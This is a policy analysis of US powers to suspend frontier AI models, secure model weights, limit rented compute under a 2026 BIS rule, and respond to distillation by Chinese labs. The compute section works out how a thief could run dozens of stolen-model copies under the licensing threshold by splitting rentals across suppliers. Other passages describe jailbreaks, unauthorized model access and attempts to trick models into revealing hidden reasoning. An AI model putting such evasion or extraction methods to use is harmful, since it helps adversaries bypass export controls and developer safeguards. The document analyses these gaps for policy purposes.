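Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the Secretary believed there was no time, he could skip this step but would have to explain why in writing.

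The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, so a decision could take up to 40 days. A provisional order would expire after at most 45 days. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against the provisional one. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill too, Commerce could have imposed and lifted it before a judge looked at the evidence.

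The bill is still much better for developers than an is-informed letter. Even a provisional order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and how the developer could fix the problem, if a fix is possible. Congress would get a copy within three days. At the hearing, the department would have to hand over all the information it had relied on and show that the evidence was adequate. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own decision.

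A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. The developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) largely rules out such challenges to export controls.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could get to court faster. It could petition the Homeland Security Secretary within 48 hours, and the petition would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The federal appeals court in Washington could then hear the case. But the order would have no expiry date, so the model could stay offline indefinitely if the court upheld it. The bill also sets no standard for the court to apply and doesn't require the Secretary to give the company a written explanation.

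### Status after the midterm elections

Neither House bill had much chance of passing in 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in September that the House had one week left to act before its election break. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on 14 September that the Senate negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

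Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Sponsors of these bills, too, will have to reintroduce them in January. Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee.

Trahan, a Democrat, is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Politico's reporting in Lau and colleagues. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency power.

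The bigger obstacle is the President. On 14 September, Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies providing for internal controls and outside auditors. Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted, and four in the Senate just to end a filibuster. A new blocking power therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind, perhaps after another incident, or Congress attaches the power to a bill he badly wants.

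### Outside evaluators and favouritism

Independent evidence about the jailbreak was scarce in June. Amodei proposed a partial remedy in an essay on 12 September. He called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Altman made the same commitment that day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments.

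Evaluators who already work inside a company could assess a reported jailbreak much faster than outsiders could. But a company that admits them voluntarily can limit what they see or ask them to leave. The industry's voluntary slowdown also carries a legal risk. Four paying subscribers have filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating it.

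The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

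This would give the Secretary better evidence, but it would not restrain him. He could issue an order that the verifier thought unnecessary, or ignore a referral about a company he liked. To protect against favouritism and grudges, Congress could require an independent assessment to find a serious danger, using the same tests for every developer, before the government could block deployment for more than a few days. The assessors would need to be independent of both developers and the government, which will be hard to arrange if developers choose their own verifiers and Commerce can revoke the verifiers' licences.

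### Discretion or fixed standards

Supporters of a discretionary power can point out that nobody can predict the next emergency. Congress could write a careful list of dangers and still omit the one that matters, much as the AI Kill Switch Act omits jailbreaks. Officials may also have secret intelligence that an adversary is already using a model, and they can't always reveal it without exposing a source. Delay can also be harmful, because the government can restore a model it withdrew by mistake but can't take back attack software that a foreign service has already saved.

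The last point is strong, but it justifies only a short interruption. The longer a model stays withdrawn, the more work customers lose, the longer defenders leave their systems unrepaired, and the less plausibly officials can say they haven't had time to investigate.

Fixed standards let a developer know before launch what it has to prevent, and make it easier to see whether officials are treating two companies differently. They also encourage people to report problems. Without fixed standards, a researcher who finds a minor jailbreak may keep quiet because reporting it could lead to a worldwide shutdown, and a company may decide not to look for jailbreaks.

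In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate's leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition argued that companies can't be trusted to write their own rules. That is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but favouritism is still a danger when the government writes the standards. The NSA's classified threshold is also a government standard, and no outsider can check how the agency applies it.

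### A serious jailbreak on the third day

Suppose a developer releases a model, and three days later a researcher shows officials a prompt that gets it to write working attacks on unpatched software used by electricity companies. No other public model can do this. Nobody has used the prompt in a real attack yet, and the developer needs two weeks to train a new filter.

Executive Order 14409 would help little, because the review period is over and the order gives the government no power to withdraw a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help either, because nobody has been hurt and the only evidence comes from a test, so Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident.

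The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to act that afternoon. A large blackout could easily do $1 billion in damage, and the researcher has shown that the model gives help people can't get elsewhere. The Secretary could suspend public access until the developer installs the new filter, while allowing approved electricity companies to keep using the model for repairs. The bill lets him write an order that applies only while a particular safeguard is missing, so the restriction could end as soon as the filter was working.

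That order would have the advantage of applying to Americans too. The developer wouldn't have to work out anyone's nationality, and an adversary couldn't get around the order by using an American account.

Suppose the prompt reveals only known flaws, which small, cheap models can also find. Officials may not be able to tell this on Friday afternoon, so a short suspension could still be a reasonable mistake. By the middle of the following week, however, they could have tried the same tasks on other models and learned that this one found nothing the others couldn't.

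If the power were purely discretionary, nobody would have to make that comparison. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to lift the order once he saw no imminent catastrophic risk, but if he refused, the developer could wait more than a month for a court. It would be better to let officials act immediately on their own judgement, then require them to prove to an independent judge within about a week that the order meets a published standard. They could show the judge secret intelligence in private. In the first version of the example, the officials would probably win. In the second, the model would be back online before most of its customers had found a replacement.

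## Stolen weights and the control of computing power

The bills that would let officials suspend a model depend on the developer controlling every copy of it. If a spy has stolen the weights, officials can shut down the developer's service, but the spy's copy will keep running. Export law in theory applies to the spy, since anyone who sends American technology to a foreign military-intelligence service may need a licence, but a spy is unlikely to comply.

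The developer also cannot see what people do with a stolen copy of its model, because the copy runs on systems the developer does not oversee. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic discovered customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees.

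A thief could copy a frontier model in hours. If it has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, the file is 1,000 gigabytes, which an unrestricted one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Officials could not discover the theft and write an order in that time. The government's useful powers therefore apply either before a theft, to the developer's security, or afterwards, to the thief's money, freedom and access to chips.

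### Security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal or misuse weights and defined five security levels. These levels are the usual way to grade a developer's security. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers at that level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly what they can spend on one operation |
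|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| **SL4** | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| **SL5** | The best state hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

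SL5 is the level that matters most for this report because a frontier model is an obvious top priority for a foreign intelligence service. RAND thought developers would need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5. Developers can start with more ordinary steps, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people and programs read them, and watching for staff who behave oddly.

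Some developers have built on this work. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's security levels for models with certain dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard that required a second person to approve access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. That January, BIS had included a similar limit on data transfers in its conditions for foreign data centres. Anthropic designed its standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, so Anthropic did not claim that it met SL4.

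Events in 2026 suggest that insiders and suppliers deserve more attention than they get. In October, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. Two weeks later, he reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat system, through flaws in other companies' software. Neither report is evidence that anyone took weights, but an intruder who can read staff messages can learn which employees have access to the weights and perhaps impersonate those employees.

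### Whether the law requires security

The federal government has mostly given advice. In April 2024 the National Security Agency and its partners, including agencies in four allied countries, recommended that operators of AI systems isolate stored weights and harden the interfaces used to access them. The recommendations are good, but companies are not required to follow them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes a little further. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights against theft, and to follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But each developer writes its own plan, and the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply fully and still have weights that a foreign state could easily steal.

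Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, has been the most persistent advocate in Washington of better protection. In April 2026 he and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage, according to his office's *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Under a compulsory standard, the companies would already have had to show this to an inspector, and the senators would not have needed to ask.

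Banks wrote again in early June, this time to officials including the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary and the National Cyber Director. He called on them to consider how the United States could protect model weights from theft by China or other adversaries, Insurance Journal reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) describes the letter as broadly supporting Executive Order 14409, the voluntary testing order that Trump had just signed. Banks saw the order as a model for addressing dangers other than hacking.

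The timing is awkward for the administration. A week after this letter, Commerce cut off foreign users who had never had the weights, but the protection of the weights themselves, which was Banks's concern, did not change.

In August, Banks warned the Treasury Secretary that models developers have built but not released might fall outside existing oversight. He recommended stronger security for these models and more protection against foreign theft (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He was right to address unreleased models, because a developer's best model is often one it is still testing, and it can be stolen before release.

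Other senators have focused on enforcement. Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner introduced four bills that August. One would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring cases under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), because smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover. Another would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time. As Siasat Daily describes them, none of the bills would set security rules for developers.

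The argument for making security compulsory is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. It may lose customers if a rival runs its model, but it doesn't pay for the damage if a foreign intelligence service uses the model to attack a power station. So it will probably spend less on security than is in the country's interest, particularly when strict controls slow its researchers.

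One fair objection to requiring security by law is that a list of specific precautions can turn into a checklist that attackers learn to work around. Another is that companies can't stop the best state hackers on their own, so it seems harsh to fine them for failing. A reasonable law would set which class of attacker a developer must be able to resist, have government hackers test the developer's defenses, and require the company to report a suspected theft within hours. It would also have to cover the cloud companies whose machines hold many copies of the weights.

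### What is known about Chinese access to Mythos

If China stole a frontier model's weights, that would be the strongest argument for such a law. The evidence falls well short of showing that this had happened, though some accounts of the June order come close to implying it.

Albergotti (2026), citing one unnamed person, reported for Semafor in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access. He could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House had found out.

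Later accounts made the claim sound firmer. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, repeated it, citing "one source", and specified Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that, according to Semafor, the group was suspected of using the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article doesn't make that connection, which would be strange because Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, while the group supposedly reached Mythos.

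There is better evidence about the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April. They were members of a private channel on the chat service Discord, and they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used his credentials along with the leaked data from the AI start-up Mercor. They reportedly built simple websites with the model. Anthropic was investigating and at the time had no sign that the group had got beyond the contractor's systems. The account does not connect the group with China.

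None of these reports claims that anyone took the weights. Albergotti writes only of access, and he warns of distillation, which a group that already had the weights would hardly need. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was illicit distillation. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and could include only what it had detected, so the report can't rule out a theft. It also doesn't show that the distillers were the group in Albergotti's story.

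Outsiders are known to have used Mythos Preview without permission in April, but it is only alleged that a China-linked group did. The June order to cut off foreign access was a crude way to stop a Chinese group from using Mythos through somebody's account, though it could have worked. If the group had the weights, the order did nothing about them.

### Prosecution and sanctions

Stealing weights is already a serious crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years, and one who steals it for commercial gain can go for up to 10. The act protects a secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it, which gives developers another reason to secure their weights. It also covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or did part of the crime in the United States, so it could cover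 a hacker in Shanghai who broke into a server in Oregon.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. While working as a Google engineer in California, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, and had secretly worked with technology companies in China. The files did not include model weights, but prosecutors could bring the same charges against an employee who took weights.

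Prosecutors could convict Ding because he lived in California. In 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of the five has stood trial. China doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States, and an officer who steals a model on his government's orders is more likely to be promoted than imprisoned. Even a conviction doesn't recover the stolen file. Google's documents had been in Ding's personal account for months before the company noticed.

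Sanctions can affect organisations that prosecutors can't reach. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the President to identify and sanction foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. He can freeze a company's American assets or stop banks from lending to it. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence to sell it American goods and technology.

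These measures would hurt a Chinese cloud company that sold access to a stolen model abroad, because it would need foreign customers and banks. They would have little effect on an intelligence agency that ran the model on its own computers. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), which supports sanctions for distillation, calls for penalties that make such attacks "cost more than they yield". That is the right test for theft too, but it is hard to meet when the stolen model is valuable enough to break into foreign governments' networks.

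Sanctions also require proof of theft. A company that runs an exact copy of an American model is fairly easy to catch, because the copy will answer like the original. If the company trains the copy further and renames it, investigators may need to see the weights. Many likely thieves are also already used to restrictions. BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, and the company still published GLM-5.2 afterward.

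### The November 2026 rule

Whoever holds stolen weights still needs computing power to run them. Until recently, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent them in other countries, and many did. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

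BIS restricted that trade with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and also removed ECCN 4E091 from the control list. The rule's main provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, while TechCrunch counted 22.

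A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. To calculate aggregate TPP, BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips the companies have access to.

Suppose a data centre in Spain has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a company from Shenzhen. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the data centre's supplier needs no licence under § 744.24. If the company rents 800 chips instead, the total is 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence. The requirement applies even if the chips arrived years ago, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer.

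BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control also covers customers from other countries who train models for a company in the restricted group or provide models to it. That would cover a Singaporean firm that ran stolen weights and sold access to a Chinese company, although the rule could be enforced only if somebody discovered the connection.

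BIS's legal authority to control rented computing power is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute for this. In most of § 744.24, BIS avoids the problem by licensing the shipment of the chip and treating the rental as the chip's end use. Its authority to demand licences from data centres that already serve these customers and want to continue is less clear. Those data centres have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, and WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

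BIS also claims that part of the restriction dates from 2023, when a rule already required a licence for chips sent to a data centre where a company from China or another listed country uses more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

### How many stolen copies fit under the threshold

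When BIS released the rule, it said its aim was to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting. It did not design the 12 million threshold with stolen weights in mind, but the threshold can be converted into a number of running copies of a model. The arithmetic that follows is illustrative and does not come from BIS.

Take the model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. To run at a useful speed, it has to fit in the memory of the chips, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes:

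1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

In practice the thief would use 16 H100s, because they usually come in servers of eight and also need memory for the text they are processing. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the text.

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP = 757.96, so 757 chips stay under the threshold

757 ÷ 16 = 47.3, so 47 copies

A Chinese company could rent enough H100s to run 47 copies of the stolen model (46 using TechCrunch's rounded figure of 750 chips) without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24, as long as the company used no more than half of the data centre.

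The number of copies depends on the hardware. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits on a single eight-chip server. The threshold then allows 94 copies, twice as many, because BIS counts TPP and ignores memory. A thief who stored each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality, could get the same number with H100s.

Each copy can also handle many conversations at once. If each of the 47 copies handled 60, together they would handle about 2,800. That would be far too few for a public chatbot with millions of users, but an intelligence service searching foreign software for flaws could do a lot of harm with that capacity.

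### Why training is easier to restrict

The same 757 chips would be nearly useless for building the model from scratch. Training the trillion-weight model in the earlier example took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Developers usually do much of this work on 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 manages about 990 trillion operations a second, and in a large training run the chips might achieve 40 per cent of that:

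757 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) = 4 × 10^8 seconds, or nearly 13 years

By then the model would be obsolete. A laboratory that wants to finish in three months needs about 50 times as many chips, which is far over the threshold and hard to hide from a supplier that questions its customers.

The thief doesn't have to do those 13 years of computing. He may want to train the model a little more, for example to remove its refusals. By the earlier formula, training it on another billion words would take around 6 × 10^21 operations, which the same chips could finish in about six hours.

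Training is also hard to divide. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so they generally need to be in one place or in closely connected places. BIS therefore adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that work as a single pool. Copies of a finished model, however, don't need to communicate with each other. A thief could rent 700 chips in Spain and another 700 from an unrelated company in Norway, and neither supplier would exceed the threshold. With enough separate suppliers, there is no fixed limit on the number of copies a thief could run.

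The rule still offers some protection against an adversary that has stolen a model's weights. Running more copies of the model finds more software flaws in a day, so an adversary that has to rent computing power in small, scattered lots gets less done than one with a whole data centre. It also has to keep uploading the stolen weights to other people's machines, and any of the owners might notice.

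BIS could lower the threshold, but to stop even one copy from running on H100s, it would have to set it below about 253,000 TPP (16 H100s at 15,832 TPP each), which is 2 per cent of the current figure. Suppliers would then need to know who ultimately owns every customer that rents two servers, and a great many of those customers are small start-ups and university departments. The current threshold is already well below the 26.9 million TPP a year that the old AI Diffusion Rule let a customer buy without a licence, and industry would fight hard against such a large further cut.

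### Chips in China and America

A thief may not need to rent computing power abroad, because a January 2026 BIS rule made some sales of H200-class chips to China possible. Under the Federal Register text, a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. That could still be a very large number of chips, and every eight H200s can run one copy of the stolen model.

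The rule's requirement that buyers screen their remote customers may work with a Chinese cloud company that wants to keep receiving chips. It won't work if the Chinese government tells the company to secretly host a project, and BIS has no inspectors who could check on site which model a server is running.

China also makes its own chips. FDD Action, which favours tighter controls, describes the ones Huawei can design as "capable if less efficient". BIS says that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world probably breaks American law, because it presumes Huawei made them without the required BIS permission. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) interprets the guidance as effectively banning anyone, American or not, from using the chips. A bank in Frankfurt will take that seriously, but it won't stop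 a Chinese intelligence agency, which can run a finished model on less efficient chips by using more of them and paying for the electricity.

Section 744.24 also leaves a gap within the United States. It requires a licence for chips that go abroad but, according to National Law Review, doesn't cover computing power rented from an American data centre. A front company could therefore rent two servers in Virginia and run stolen American weights on them. Trade secret law and other laws would forbid this, but § 744.24 wouldn't require the supplier to check for it. The obvious fix is to require American data centres to identify their large customers too.

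The effect of denying China chips depends on how many it already has. The China AI Power Report Act, one of the Husted and Warner bills, would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to report to Congress every year on China's chips, factories, data centres and computing capacity, and on its attempts to evade export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill by 47 votes to 0 in January 2026. If the reports showed that China had tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare, Congress would have good reason to focus on securing the weights.

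## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation exploits a failure in the developer's control over who may use the model. Better security around the weights does not stop it, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Anthropic refuses to sell access to companies in China or to their foreign subsidiaries, and it accuses Chinese laboratories of gaining access anyway through thousands of false accounts.

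### How a rival learns from answers

The laboratory needs a model of its own, called the student, and a large set of questions. It sends the questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to reproduce them. For each token of a saved answer, the student estimates the probability that this token comes next. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss:

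loss = −Σ log p(next token | question and answer so far)

The loss falls as the student gives higher probabilities to the teacher's words. With enough examples, the student answers new questions the way the teacher would.

The reasoning a teacher model writes before its answer is more useful for training than the answer alone because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. Anthropic's models now show users only a summary of their reasoning, and several laboratories have allegedly tried to trick them into revealing the full version. A laboratory can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude this way.

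Copying a model this way takes little computing power. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, though programming sessions are often much longer, that is 151 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 20 trillion in the earlier training example. By the same formula, training a student with 50 billion active parameters on those tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^22 operations, a tiny fraction of the 2025 threshold.

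The student doesn't get the teacher's weights, design or training data. It learns mainly the skills that the questions draw out, and it still needs a capable base model to start from. The teacher's refusals and filters don't carry over. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, blocking every dangerous answer would not prevent dangerous abilities from being copied. But the finding comes from Anthropic's own research, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

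### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported new campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Because the figures cover different periods, they are more useful for judging the scale of each campaign than for ranking the companies.

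| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | No figure |
| **Z.ai (Zhipu)** | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
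| **Xiaomi** | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| **SenseTime** | None | No figure |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had told two senators in June about 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Either the campaign grew very quickly that summer or Anthropic later identified traffic it had missed.

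Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence". It compared internet addresses, technical records attached to the requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. Some of the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

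This is good evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately, but outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek employees and that Google documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that these companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data, so it is unclear how far the advisory independently confirms the accusations.

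TechInformed reported that the three laboratories had not answered Anthropic's February claims. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also did not immediately respond to the advisory, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have distilled Chinese models.

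Anthropic and the White House accept that distillation is often legitimate, so a general defence of the method doesn't answer the allegation of fraud. Chinese officials were more flexible in private. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times, reports that they met the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

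### How much distillation contributes

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rival's model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole.

Experiments show that training on another model's answers can greatly improve a particular skill. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all its reasoning, whereas a laboratory copying Claude usually can't see all of Claude's. The Qwen model was also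 tiny by 2026 standards.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. The documents show that the practice is common, but they don't show how much it contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

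Z.ai planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Z.ai relied on distillation enough that losing some of it helped delay a major model. Yet the company released GLM-5.4 that same month and claims it performs as well as models several times its size.

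Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers a plausible explanation in Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. He expects the safeguards to hurt most in post-training, when a developer refines a model between major releases. Limits on computing power should matter more for the pre-training runs behind flagship models. Distillation probably gives Chinese laboratories a cheap way to improve models they could already build, and officials who treat it as the main explanation for those models overstate its role.

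### What the government can do about it

Distillation is not itself illegal, as Reuters notes, so the government needs some other ground for punishing it.

| Response | Legal basis | Required proof | Target | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warnings and information sharing** | Agencies' ordinary powers | None beyond the agencies' own assessment | American developers and cloud companies, which are free to ignore the advice | In use since April |
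| **Entity List** | The EAR, 15 C.F.R. § 744.11 | Specific facts giving reasonable cause to believe a company acts against US security or foreign policy interests | The laboratory, through its suppliers | Threatened; no listing for distillation confirmed |
| **Treasury sanctions** | The 2023 trade-secrets sanctions act, or IEEPA | Under the 2023 act, significant theft of trade secrets that seriously threatens security or the economy | The laboratory, its executives and its finances | Threatened; none confirmed |
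| **A law against distillation** | A new act of Congress | Whatever Congress chooses | Probably foreign laboratories | None known to have passed |
| **Liability for American hosts** | Existing trade-secret law | The model uses a stolen secret, and the host knew or should have known | Cloud companies that offer the model | Untested |

The government's easiest response is to issue a warning. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo on distillation. According to an analysis from Fudan University, he called for the government and companies to share information and coordinate defences, and for officials to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

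The more detailed September advisory asked developers to look for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscriptions, and to share what they find with cloud companies and other developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. It also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could work, but a developer that suspects the wrong customer would secretly give an honest business worse answers.

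A warning is useful because developers can act on it the same day. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards spoiled its attempts. The staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. This is a good reason to share defences across the industry. Banning accounts is less effective on its own. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second group of accounts.

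Adding a laboratory to the Entity List would do little to stop its queries, because BIS's guidance treats use of a cloud service as outside its rules. Z.ai was already on the list when Anthropic caught it in June and July 2026. Listing would make it harder for a laboratory to buy equipment and could scare off investors. That would punish distillation and perhaps deter it, but the laboratory could keep querying the model through false accounts.

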